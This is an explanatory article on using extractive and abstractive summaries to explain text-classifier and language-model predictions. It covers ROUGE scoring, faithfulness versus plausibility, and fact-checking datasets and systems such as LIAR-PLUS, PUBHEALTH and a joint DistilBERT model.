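# Using text summaries to explain the predictions of language models and text classifiers

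## How a summary can explain a model's prediction

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into two categories, and a fact-checking system may sort claims into true, false and grades in between. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and a large language model can also do the job if a user asks it for a label. Such a model may compute its answer from billions of learned numbers, and neither its users nor its builders can tell from those numbers why a particular text got its label. Researchers have tried many ways to explain each prediction. One is to give the reader a summary, a short text that is supposed to show why the model answered as it did. The model whose prediction needs explaining is the *target model*. The model or component that produces the summary is the *summarizer*, which may be the same system as the target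 model.

Film reviews are a common testing ground. The IMDB collection holds 50,000 labelled reviews, and the labels come from the reviewers' own scores. According to Bacco, Cimino and colleagues (2021), in *Extractive Summarization for Explainable Sentiment Analysis using Transformers*, a score of 4 out of 10 or lower makes a review negative and 7 or higher makes it positive, which leaves out the middle. Here is an invented review by someone who gave the film a 4:

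> The opening half hour is the best thing this director has done in years. The two leads are funny together, and the harbour looks wonderful at night. Then the plot stops making sense. By the last act I no longer cared who had stolen the boat. My daughter enjoyed it more than I did. I wanted to like this film, and I was bored for most of it.

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative. The label matches the review's score, though much of the text is praise. A summary offered as the explanation could take two forms.

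An *extractive summary* consists of sentences copied from the source, such as "Then the plot stops making sense. I wanted to like this film, and I was bored for most of it."

An *abstractive summary* puts the content into new words: "The reviewer liked the cast and the photography but found the story confusing and dull."

The extractive summary copies the reviewer's words, so it doesn't misquote them, but it can still mislead by what it leaves out, and this one omits all the praise. The abstractive summary keeps the review's balance, but a summarizer that writes its own sentences can add claims that aren't in the source. Researchers therefore check such summaries for *factual consistency*, meaning agreement between a summary and the text it summarizes.

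### Scoring a summary

The usual way to grade a summary automatically is to compare it with a reference summary that a person wrote. The standard score for this is ROUGE. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced it because human grading was slow and expensive: even a simple manual evaluation for one large summarization contest would have taken over 3,000 hours. The basic version, ROUGE-N, counts runs of N consecutive words. With a single reference the formula is:

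ROUGE-N = (N-word runs that the summary shares with the reference) ÷ (N-word runs in the reference)

Lin's example shows how ROUGE-2 works and where it fails. The reference is "police killed the gunman", which contains three two-word runs: "police killed", "killed the" and "the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares only the last of them, so its ROUGE-2 score is 1/3. The candidate "the gunman kill police" also shares only "the gunman", so it gets the same score, although it reverses who killed whom. Counting single words doesn't separate them either, since each candidate has three of the reference's four words. A variant called ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps, correctly scores the first candidate higher, at 3/4 compared with 2/4 for the second.

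ROUGE has a further limit when it is used to evaluate explanations. It measures how closely a text resembles what a person wrote, and its formula doesn't include the target model. A summary of the boat review could match a human reference word for word without containing any information about the classifier.

### The analogy between explaining and summarizing

*Explainability Meets Text Summarization* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2024), a survey of work that joins the two fields, draws an analogy that suggests why a summary might explain a prediction. An explanation is meant to draw concise, useful information from a complex model, much as a summary is meant to draw the essentials from a long text. On this view, explaining a prediction amounts to summarizing it, and summarizing a document is a way of explaining it.

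Explanations, like summaries, leave things out, and people still find summaries useful. This helps answer a well-known objection to *post hoc explanations*, which are produced after the prediction and so cannot have influenced it. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the model and would make the original unnecessary, so a post hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. The same reasoning would apply to every summary, since one that kept everything would be the original text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly accept that any interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, and they ask for a graded standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

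The analogy between summarizing a text and explaining a prediction fails because readers can check only the summary against its source. A reader who doubts the abstractive summary above can go back to the six sentences and check whether the reviewer really praised the cast. The causes of the *label* lie in the model's computation, which no reader can compare with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough for that, they would not need the explanation.

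An accurate summary can fail to explain a prediction, as the boat review shows. Suppose the training data happened to contain thirty hostile reviews of one bad film about a boat, and the classifier learned to treat "boat" as a sign of a negative review. Changing "boat" to "car" in the example then flips the label to positive. The label depends on a word that neither summary mentions, even though both describe the review accurately and make the label look sensible.

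### Justifying a label and explaining a choice

Each of those two summaries is a *justification*, a text that gives reasons why a label is correct, regardless of what made the model choose it. An explanation in the stricter sense would have to mention the boat. *Faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation and what led the target model to its prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation, and the summaries of the boat review are very plausible.

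In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for automated decisions about people, such as credit scoring and university admissions. An explanation, in their terms, describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. They also find the legal vocabulary unsettled. The European Union's AI Act requires comprehensible explanations without defining the word, and it refers to accountability but never requires a justification as such.

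A faithful explanation and a justification cannot replace each other. "The classifier reacted to the word *boat*" is a faithful explanation, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that the review is negative. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* reports the same complaint from medicine, that showing how a model arrived at its output does not show that a doctor should accept the output as true. A good justification can support a correct label but mislead the reader about how the classifier works. That reader will expect the classifier to be right about the next review too, even if it is a positive review of a film about boats. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) warn in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's biases in this way and lead people to trust it without good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg worry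 about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing text, and mistakes the text for the model's actual reasoning.

A justification can still help someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, as long as it gives a sound account of the evidence, whoever or whatever wrote it. It becomes a problem when a system presents it as the model's own reasons.

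Research has often blurred the two, partly because of the data. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations, which researchers use to train models to explain themselves and to grade the results. It describes these explanations as human justifications for the true label. Annotators answer the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" by saying why the label fits. An annotator who marks "I was bored for most of it" as the telling sentence has never seen the classifier. A model trained to imitate such answers learns to justify labels, so its explanation won't mention the boat.

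### What the summary condenses

Work under the heading of summaries as explanations covers at least three different kinds of source text.

The simplest text to summarize is the input itself. Both summaries of the film review shorten the same text that the classifier was given. Any wording that affected the prediction is somewhere in that text, so a well-chosen extract could in principle contain it.

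A summary can also condense evidence about the correct answer. In fact-checking, the input is a claim too short to summarize, such as a politician's sentence about unemployment, so the summarizer condenses articles or reports that bear on whether the claim is true. For the film review, the equivalent would be a digest of what other critics thought of the plot. The LIAR-PLUS dataset, which Dhaini and colleagues and Wiegreffe and Marasović both describe, takes its explanations from the summaries that professional fact-checkers wrote for their own verdicts. These summaries existed before any model made a prediction and were originally written to justify those verdicts.

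Many language models now generate a *reasoning trace*, a text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts such step-by-step text among the ways a language model might explain its own decisions. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace that the user sees in its place. The analogy holds better here because the source is again a text, and somebody with access to it can compare the two. That comparison doesn't show how far the trace itself reflects the computation that produced the answer.

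### How closely the summary is tied to the prediction

The source does not specify how the summary relates to the prediction. Surveys usually divide explanations into two kinds according to this relationship. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) calls a method self-explaining if it generates the explanation along with the prediction, using information the model produces while predicting, and post hoc if it needs a further operation afterwards. This division is too coarse for summaries, so it helps to distinguish four arrangements, ordered from the loosest connection between summary and prediction to the tightest.

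The link between summary and prediction is loosest when a separate system writes the summary. That system receives the review, perhaps with the label, and produces a text that fits. Language models have made this easy, and Zhao and colleagues note research that uses them to explain other models' predictions post hoc. Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators trained on human explanations, where plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed.

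*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) provides a framework for stating exactly what is missing. Let f be the target model and x the review. Someone who learns the label knows that f is one of the functions that give x that label. A useful explanation should narrow this set to the functions that would also have received the same explanation. If a summarizer is given only the review and the label, and always writes the same text for the same pair, every function in the set gets an identical summary and the set does not shrink. The classifier that reacts to boats gets the same two sentences as a classifier that weighs up the plot. A reader may learn a good deal about the film from them but learns nothing about f beyond its label.

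An explanation method must query the model to avoid this problem, but querying may not be enough. The same paper argues that common post hoc methods, which do query the model, are still uninformative unless one can assume something about what kind of function f is.

A tighter arrangement is to train one model to produce both the label and the text. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) call such models self-rationalizing in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. (In the narrow sense, a *rationale* is the part of the input said to support a prediction, but they also use the word for freely written explanations.) They point out that even though the label and text come from the same network, a large model could learn to do both tasks well without relying on shared information. For example, it could learn from the labels that boats are bad and from the human explanations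 to talk about plots.

The summarizer can also build the summary from the classifier's own scores. Bacco and colleagues did this with attention weights, which control how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, and took the sentences with the highest weights as the summary. *Explainable sentiment analysis*, the journal version of that work, also describes a classifier that scores each sentence separately, combines the scores into a label and uses the same scores to pick the summary. With such a system, if the boat sentence strongly affects the label, it should score high and have a real chance of appearing in the summary.

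The value of this depends on whether the scores track influence, and not everyone who selects sentences this way claims that they do. In *Decision-Focused Summarization*, Hsu and Tan (2021) choose sentences that lead the target model to nearly the same output as the full text. They say they are interested in whether the sentences support the decision, and that whether the model uses them is a separate question. For example, "I was bored for most of it" could yield a negative label on its own even if the part about the boat had decided the label for the full review.

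The strictest arrangement makes the summary the only input to the prediction. One component selects or writes a short text, and a second component predicts the label from that text alone. This works only if the summary has *sufficiency*, meaning that it contains enough information to reach the answer without the rest of the input. In the example, if the summary leaves out the boat sentence, the second component cannot use it. Wiegreffe and colleagues call such pipelines faithful by construction, with caveats. One caveat is that the first component is as opaque as any other network. It may have picked the two gloomy sentences *because* the input contained the word "boat", and the summary would not show this.

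Each tighter arrangement gives the real causes of a prediction a better chance to affect the summary, but researchers still have to test whether they did. Even when a model is supposed to be interpretable by design, Jacovi and Goldberg treat its explanations as unproven until someone has verified them.

### A small literature under this name

When Dhaini and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, they found 17 papers that explain how summarization models work, and only a handful that go in the other direction and use summaries to explain something else. Apart from the dataset review by Wiegreffe and Marasović, they discuss six works, and these differ a good deal:

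- LIAR-PLUS, the fact-checking dataset, by Alhindi and colleagues (2018).
- A system by Atanasova and colleagues (2020) that extracts sentences to explain fact-checking verdicts. It used ROUGE-2 to measure how similar candidate sentences were to the human justification.
- A comparison of extractive and abstractive methods for the same purpose by Russo and colleagues (2023), in which a combination of the two did best when training data was available.
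- A search engine for scientific papers by Hongwimol and colleagues (2021), which shows why it returned a paper by summarizing the abstract in the light of the user's query.
- The film review classifier by Bacco and colleagues.
- Work by Vakharia and colleagues (2024) on spotting invented content in summaries, which is about the reliability of summarizers more than about explaining a prediction.

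Going by the survey's descriptions, only the film review system builds its summary from the internal weights of the classifier it is meant to explain. In 2021, Bacco and colleagues believed they were the first to propose summaries as explanations of document classification.

The survey's count is probably too low, because its search required the exact phrase "text summarization" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. The survey omits Hsu and Tan's paper, which builds summaries directly from a model's predictions. It also omits Pugoy and Kao's *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization-Based Representations for Accurate and Explainable Collaborative Filtering* (2021), which uses extractive summaries to explain a recommender system's output. Neither paper has the phrase in its title or abstract.

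A much larger body of work also does nearly the same thing under other names. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe "highlights", which are short, coherent parts of the input that are sufficient to replace the original text when making the prediction. Highlights made of whole sentences are hard to distinguish from an extractive summary written for one label. Much of the evidence on whether summaries can explain predictions therefore comes from research on rationales and free-text explanations.

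## Summaries written by a separate system to justify a label

Researchers need many examples of good justifications to train a summarizer that justifies labels, and fact-checkers publish them every day. Organizations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain write articles that weigh the evidence for a public claim and give a verdict, usually with a few sentences on why the verdict fits. The article can serve as the source text, the verdict as the label and the short justification as the reference summary, so researchers could use existing summarization methods and the ROUGE metric almost unchanged.

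Such summaries could also help professional fact-checkers, who can take hours or days to check one claim. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, add that social media users tend not to click through to fact-checking articles, or avoid reading them because they are long.

### Where the reference justifications came from

In *Where is your Evidence*, Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) built LIAR-PLUS, an early collection of these justifications, though their aim was to improve classifiers. They started from LIAR, a set of 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". A program copied the closing section of PolitiFact's article on each statement, usually headed "Our ruling" or "Summing up", or the last five sentences if there was no such section. It then deleted the sentence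 that gave the verdict, because the classifier would read this text before choosing a label. As Russo and colleagues point out, a sentence such as "this statement is false" would have made the task trivial.

In those experiments, the classifier received the justification as evidence before making its prediction. On the six-way task, this raised a simple classifier's F1 score from 0.25 to 0.37. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 1 when there are neither. The improved score is still poor, given that the justification was written to support the right answer. For about half of the validation claims, no version of the classifier chose the right label.

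The classifiers were basic, but a text can also be hard to interpret once the verdict is removed. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) gives an example in which someone named Johnson called a 1969 blowout the last major oil spill. According to the justification, this is "not factually correct" and singling out 1969 "makes no sense". The ruling was "half-true", though a reader would probably guess "false".

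Later researchers, including Atanasova and colleagues in that 2020 paper, used the same texts as reference explanations for summarizers to imitate, which made the shortcuts in the extraction matter more. Russo and colleagues compared the five-sentence substitutes with the genuine closing sections, found the substitutes too poor to use, and removed them. They also restored the verdict sentences. Their cleaned version, LIAR++, has 6,451 claims.

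### PUBHEALTH and its two separate models

*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) presents PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 claims about health. Each claim has an explanation and one of four labels: true, false, mixture or unproven. The claims come from five fact-checking sites, two news agencies and a site that reviews health journalism.

Journalists wrote all the explanations, but not always to explain a verdict. For the 4,103 claims from the Associated Press and Reuters, more than a third of the total, Kotonya and Toni assumed that every headline was true and used the article's opening paragraph as the explanation. For example, the claim "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths" is paired with a sentence about a man who told lawmakers that he had lost his wife and son to the tainted drug. Nobody had disputed the headline or reached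 a verdict on it. A summarizer trained on pairs like this learns to write the opening of a news story.

The system has two models. The classifier receives the claim and the five sentences in the article most similar to it, and predicts a label. The best version labeled 69.7% of the test claims correctly. The summarizer receives the claim and all the article's sentences, and writes an explanation in new words. Kotonya and Toni built the summarizer by taking a model already trained to summarize news and training it further on the journalists' explanations.

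The summarizer doesn't receive the classifier's prediction or any other label, so its explanations would be identical if the classifier answered at random. Kotonya and Toni acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work to generate explanations that are compatible with the predicted label.

The outputs were middling summaries. ROUGE scores from here on are F1 scores out of 100, which also penalize a summary for extra words. The summarizer trained on health claims had a ROUGE-1 score of 32.3, and one trained on other topics had 31.4. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 29.0. Some of the outputs were hard to follow. One claim was that under Obamacare, patients 76 and older had to be admitted by their own doctor for Medicare to cover a hospital stay. For this claim, the health-trained summarizer's output included the sentence "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage."

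Kotonya and Toni thought ROUGE gave an incomplete picture, so they defined three properties of a coherent explanation. The definitions rely on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Let the explanation consist of sentences e₁ to eₙ, and let C be the claim.

- *Strong global coherence*: every sentence eᵢ entails C.
- *Weak global coherence*: no sentence eᵢ entails the negation of C, so nothing in the explanation contradicts the claim.
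- *Local coherence*: no sentence eᵢ entails the negation of another sentence eⱼ, so the explanation doesn't contradict itself.

Five people judged the explanations of 25 test claims. Kotonya and Toni also checked the whole test set automatically with models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed, with the automatic results from one of the three inference models they tried.

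| Explanations | Judged by | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' | People | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| Journalists' | Inference model | 2.7 | 87.5 | 54.8 |
| Summarizer trained on other topics | People | 53.6 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| Summarizer trained on other topics | Inference model | 0.7 | 84.6 | 50.2 |
| Summarizer trained on health | People | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |
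| Summarizer trained on health | Inference model | 2.5 | 84.0 | 62.4 |

Training on health claims did not improve the explanations in every respect, since people found the health-trained summarizer's explanations more likely to contradict the claim. Small differences in the human ratings mean little, because they cover only 25 claims and agreement between the judges was often weak.

The definitions have a bigger problem with false claims. A good explanation of why a claim is false *should* contradict it, so Kotonya and Toni count a contradiction as neutral if the claim's label is "false". Under this rule, no explanation of a false claim can fail the automatic test of weak coherence. A good explanation always fails the strong test, because neutral sentences don't entail the claim, while a bad one that endorses the false claim in every sentence passes. This must account for some of the tiny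 automatic scores for strong coherence, and Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment is a poor measure of it. Their human judges answered looser questions about whether the explanation was relevant to the claim and whether its sentences disagreed.

None of the three properties involves the classifier's prediction. They compare the explanation with the claim, with the true label and with itself.

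### Choosing sentences by the claim

Russo and colleagues tested which summarization method comes closest to what fact-checkers write, without using a classifier. They set up 960 combinations of methods and data, using two datasets: LIAR++ and a new set of 1,838 claims from Full Fact. Full Fact's justifications average about 30 words, compared with 114 for PolitiFact's.

They tried three ways of extracting sentences. One keeps the opening of the article, another picks the sentences most central to the article, and the third picks those most similar to the claim. The extract can serve as the justification itself, or an abstractive summarizer can rewrite it. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, with a version of Google's Pegasus doing the rewriting.

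| Method | LIAR++ | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the article | 34.7 | 25.8 |
| Most central sentences | 37.3 | 26.7 |
| Sentences most similar to the claim | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| The same sentences, rewritten without further training | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Rewritten after training on the extracts | 46.3 | 31.9 |
| Rewritten after training on the extracts and the claim | 47.6 | 35.5 |

The best extraction method used the claim to select text. Extracts usually beat rewritten summaries when there was no training data. With training data, combining extraction and rewriting worked best, and it worked even better when the summarizer could also read the claim.

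Part of that last gain could be an artefact, because PolitiFact's justifications tend to open by repeating the claim, and a summarizer that copies it will get a higher ROUGE score. Russo and colleagues warn that a useless text consisting of "It is not true that" followed by the claim would score well. Copying can't be the only cause, though, since the gain was larger on Full Fact, which repeats its claims much less.

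An example from the Full Fact data shows how similarity to the claim can miss the fact-checkers' point. The claim was that Covid-19 vaccinations in the UK had caused 1,400 deaths and injured a million people. The extracted sentences repeat the claim and then report just over 1,470 deaths *following* a vaccination, which reads like confirmation. The rewritten version explains that a death reported after a vaccination is no proof that the vaccine caused it.

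Scores fell sharply when Russo and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The Pegasus summarizer's score on LIAR++ fell from 47.6 to 24.4 when it was trained on Full Fact instead of LIAR++, and its score on Full Fact fell from 35.5 to 28.6 when it was trained on LIAR++ instead. They attribute the drops to differences in house style rather than worse writing, but they support this only with examples and ran no human evaluation. A summarizer trained on both datasets scored 47.3 on LIAR++ and 36.7 on Full Fact, so a single model can handle both styles.

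One of these examples concerns a claim that university applications in the UK had fallen by 4%. The summarizer trained on PolitiFact's texts wrote a reasonable paragraph and ended it with "We rate this claim True", a formula that Full Fact doesn't use. The rating happened to fit. In other cases the summarizers wrote "we rate this statement as false" about true statements, because justifications in the PolitiFact training data so often end with that sentence. It reads like the report of a decision, but the system contained no classifier and the summarizer received no label.

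### Large language models as the summarizer

*Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) used PUBHEALTH again, this time to test seven large language models, including GPT-4 and several smaller open models. These models are now old, but the experiment is unusually careful about human judgement. The researchers first had GPT-3.5 shorten each article. For the explanation task, they gave each model the shortened article, the claim and a label Z, with the instruction: "Using only the context provided, explain why the claim veracity is Z."

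Unlike Kotonya and Toni's summarizer, these models see a label, but it is the correct label from the dataset, not a model's prediction. The shortened article may also reveal the label. In one case, the claim was that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert system for missing children, and the shortened article begins by stating that this is false. With no worked examples in its instructions, the Llama model returned the shortened article almost verbatim as its explanation. With some examples, it wrote a single sentence saying that the programme was not shut down.

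Five annotators spent about 250 hours checking 520 explanations against seven criteria, such as whether the text contradicted itself or the context, added or left out information, and allowed a reader to work out the correct label. Their judgments ranked the models differently from the ROUGE scores. On the explanation task, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model fine-tuned on the journalists' explanations had a ROUGE-L score of 27, while GPT-4 without examples had 16. But 37% of GPT-4's explanations met all seven criteria, compared with 25% of Vicuna's.

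The journalists' own explanations scored lowest, at 19%. Zarharan and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the dataset and partly to the journalists' use of outside sources: about half of their explanations contained information that the shortened article lacked. The low score therefore doesn't show that journalists explain badly, since annotators who saw only the shortened article would mark down explanations that drew on further research. Still, ROUGE scores were higher for texts that resembled the explanations these annotators rated lowest.

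The experiment couldn't show what happens when the label is wrong, because Z was always correct. A working system would have to use its own classifier's guess as Z, and even the best classifier in the same study, with an F1 of 72 out of 100 averaged over the four labels, made plenty of mistakes. Whenever that guess was wrong, the summarizer would be told to justify an error. Kotonya and Toni's arrangement is safer because a summarizer that works from the article alone may contradict a wrong label, which could alert the reader. Making the explanation compatible with the prediction, as they proposed, would remove that warning unless the text also reflected how the classifier had reached its answer.

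Zarharan and colleagues also had models give a label and an explanation together, without including the correct label in the instructions. The annotators mostly preferred these explanations, which were shorter, averaging 94 words compared with 123 for the others.

### Justifications in 2025 and 2026

Newer work uses stronger models and replaces some of the word-matching, but it still judges explanations mainly by their quality as texts. *FaithLens* (2025) presents a system that detects statements in generated text that the source doesn't support, and explains its verdicts. The language model GPT-5-mini graded explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. Those from OpenAI's o3 averaged 91.9 across the three criteria, and those from the older GPT-4o averaged 82.4. Three students also compared explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o on 120 examples, using the same criteria.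 A grader can apply all three criteria without knowing how the system reached its verdict.

A system can write explanations that score well and still give poor verdicts. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) describes a framework in which a reasoning model checks claims together with a human expert, whom the researchers simulated for the automatic tests. They compared the generated explanations with the experts' own using ROUGE-L and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that runs up to 1. In two sets of results, the explanations had BERTScores of 0.87 and 0.81 and ROUGE-L scores of 23 and 13, while the F1 for the verdicts was only 0.28 and 0.32. The BERTScores are less impressive than they look, because any two fluent texts on the same subject score fairly high. The researchers also scored the model's reasoning trace by comparing it with the published fact-checking article, which they took as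 a proxy for the expert's reasoning, so a high score would show only that the model's text resembles what an expert wrote.

*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) measures how consistently language models judge the same claim. The researchers asked models for a verdict and an explanation on scientific claims that were all false or misleading, ran every input three times, and recorded how often all three verdicts agreed. This is a useful check on any justification, because if a model calls a claim incorrect on one run and correct on the next, the evidence was identical both times and can't account for the difference.

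### A search engine that explains its results

Outside fact-checking, it can be harder to say what a summary is meant to explain. ESRA (Hongwimol, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2021), a search engine for research papers, attaches a short text to each result to tell the user why the paper was selected.

ESRA uses separate processes to rank papers and to explain the results. To rank papers, it searches titles and abstracts for the query and orders the matches by a text-matching score combined with citations per day. To explain a result, it uses a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and their relations that the researchers extracted from about 23,000 abstracts. It finds the concepts that link the query to the paper and selects the sentences of the abstract that mention them. If a sentence mentions more than one of these concepts, ESRA includes it twice to give it more weight. A language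 model called T5 then summarizes the selected sentences.

The text depends on the query. For the paper that introduced the language model BERT, a search for "BERT" produces a general description of the model, while a search for "SQuAD", a question-answering test, produces a list of the model's test scores.

Unlike Russo's experiments, ESRA makes a decision that one could explain, since it ranks papers. But the summary leaves out half of the reason for the ranking. Two papers with identical abstracts, one with a thousand citations and the other with none, could appear far apart in the list with the same explanation. The summary describes how a paper relates to the query, which is a justification for reading it.

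ESRA worked fairly well for that purpose. The 32 computer scientists and engineers who tried it rated the explanations 4.25 out of 5 for being easy to understand and 4.22 for helping them screen papers faster. They rated usefulness lower, at 3.94, which the researchers attribute to summaries that hardly differed from the abstract. These ratings don't measure whether the text describes the ranking correctly.

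### Evidence for a risk level that experts had assigned

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest run by CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology. The contest used posts from a Reddit forum where people write about suicidal thoughts. In an earlier project, human experts had read the posts and assigned each author a risk level. The contest covered 125 authors at low, moderate or severe risk. Teams received each author's posts and risk level, and had to highlight the passages that supported the level and summarize the evidence.

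The teams' models had no prediction to explain. The summaries could at best explain the experts' decision, and even that link is weak, because other people wrote the reference summaries. Two graduate students in clinical psychology wrote them after reading the posts and looking for evidence that fitted the level already given. Their summaries are therefore informed justifications of someone else's judgement. Chim and colleagues state that the summaries do not constitute explanations of suicide risk.

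The scoring method was lenient. An inference model estimated the probability that each sentence of a submitted summary contradicted each sentence of the reference, and the consistency score was one minus the average probability. Vague sentences scored well because they contradicted nothing. All 14 teams that submitted summaries scored between 0.873 and 0.979. The winners gave their model the risk level and the author's saddest posts, and found that choosing posts by sadness helped a lot.

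One team did connect its summaries to a classifier. It trained a model to predict risk, used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, to find the phrases behind the model's decisions, and had a language model summarize those phrases. This is much closer to explaining a prediction, although it still relies on SHAP's estimates and on a summarizer that may distort them. The team came twelfth, with a score of 0.934. Its method differed from the others' in many ways, so the ranking doesn't show that linking the summaries to a classifier lowered its score. But the contest had no way to reward that link. If a classifier had relied on an irrelevant phrase, a summary that accurately reported this would have been less similar to the students' summary and might have lost points.

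### What a reader needs from a justification

These systems can still help readers who only want to know whether a claim is true. For the vaccine rumour, they can get the answer from the sentence about deaths *following* vaccination, but not from the weights of a neural network. Russo and colleagues argue that a bare label may even entrench a false belief, so people need reasons, but only a few. Readers can also check these reasons, for instance by looking up a figure that the justification cites from a medicines regulator.

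This defence depends on good evidence being available, as it was in the experiments. LIAR++, the Full Fact set and much of PUBHEALTH pair each claim with an article that a professional had already written to settle it. Russo and colleagues list this among their limitations. No such article exists for a new rumour, so the system has to find and weigh the evidence itself. Kumar, Garg and colleagues judged in *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) that earlier automated fact-checkers were not accurate enough for real-world use. The less reliable the verdicts are, the more readers need to know when to distrust them, and a fluent argument for the verdict doesn't help them decide.

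Professional fact-checkers seem to want both a justification for the label and an account of how the model reached it. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews about automated tools in which fact-checkers asked for explanations that refer to specific evidence and point out uncertainty and gaps, which a good justification can do. They also wanted explanations to trace the model's reasoning path. This makes sense because people who use the same tool on many claims have to decide how far to rely on it next time.

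Some systems now present statements about the model alongside the evidence. In the user study *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants see a claim, a language model's verdict, a certainty score, and an explanation of which parts of the evidence raised or lowered the system's certainty. They can check whether a quoted passage is accurate and relevant, but not whether it made the system less certain.

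## Training one model to produce both the label and the summary

A summarizer that runs separately from the classifier has no information about how the classifier reached its verdict. One remedy is to train a single network to do both jobs, in the hope that the label and the summary will depend on the same things. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, the 2020 paper with the oil-spill example, was the first to try this for fact-checking. It compares a joint model with two separate models trained on the same data, so the results give some idea of what joint training adds.

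### Choosing the sentences a journalist would choose

The data came from LIAR-PLUS. After filtering, PolitiFact's articles averaged 904 words in 39 sentences, and the journalists' justifications averaged 89 words in four sentences. The system reads a claim and the article with its justification removed. It then copies four sentences from the article as the explanation and picks one of the six truth ratings.

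A network needs examples of correct selections to learn this, but the journalists had written their justifications in their own words. The researchers therefore used a program to find, for each claim, the four sentences in the article that overlapped most with the justification, as measured by ROUGE-2. These sentences got the target value 1 and the rest got 0. Together, the target sentences score 43.6 on ROUGE-1, which is roughly the highest score an extract of that length could reach.

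The two separate models start from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that converts text into numerical features. The summarizer uses these features to estimate the probability that each sentence belongs in the explanation, and the four most probable sentences become the summary. The classifier has its own copy of DistilBERT and assigns a probability to each of the six ratings.

In the joint model, one DistilBERT serves both tasks, and a further layer lets them exchange features. Let h_E stand for the features used for the explanation and h_F for those used for fact-checking. In simplified form, the layer computes:

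new h_E = α_EE · h_E + α_EF · h_F

new h_F = α_FE · h_E + α_FF · h_F

The network learns the four α weights during training. If α_EF is zero, the explanation task uses none of the fact-checking features at this point, and a larger value gives them more weight. (The full version has two sets of features for each task and also learns how to combine them.) Two output layers then turn the mixed features into sentence probabilities p_E and rating probabilities p_F.

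Training minimizes a weighted sum of two penalties:

L = γ · H(p_E, y_E) + η · H(p_F, y_F)

Here y_E is the set of target sentences and y_F is the correct rating. H is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The best weights were γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. These weights brought the two penalties to roughly the same size, so the explanation didn't count nine times as much as the rating.

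Neither penalty measures whether the explanation matches the predicted rating. If the joint model picks the same four sentences, its explanation penalty is the same whether it rates the claim "true" or "pants on fire". Any link between the summary and the label has to come from the shared features.

### What joint training changed

The table compares the separate models with the joint one. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the six ratings. The last four rows give average ranks from 1 to 3, where lower is better, and also include the journalists' justifications.

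| Measure | Journalists | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 of the rating | – | 0.313 | 0.323 |
| ROUGE-1 of the explanation | – | 35.70 | 35.13 |
| ROUGE-2 of the explanation | – | 13.51 | 12.90 |
| Rank for coverage | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Rank for non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Rank for non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| Overall rank | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 |

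Joint training made the ratings slightly better and the explanations slightly less like the journalists' texts. With only 1,255 test claims, the gain of 0.01 in F1 could easily be due to chance. The ratings were poor with or without joint training. Even a classifier of the same design that received the journalists' justifications reached an F1 of only 0.443.

The ranks come from three annotators, who compared the three explanations for each of 40 claims without knowing the source of each explanation. All three ranked the joint model's explanations ahead of the separate summarizer's for coverage, because they left out fewer important points. Two of the three also preferred them overall. But the annotators often disagreed about individual claims. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.26 for coverage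 and 0.32 for the overall ranking. For non-contradiction it was −0.1, so those ranks can't be used to compare the explanations.

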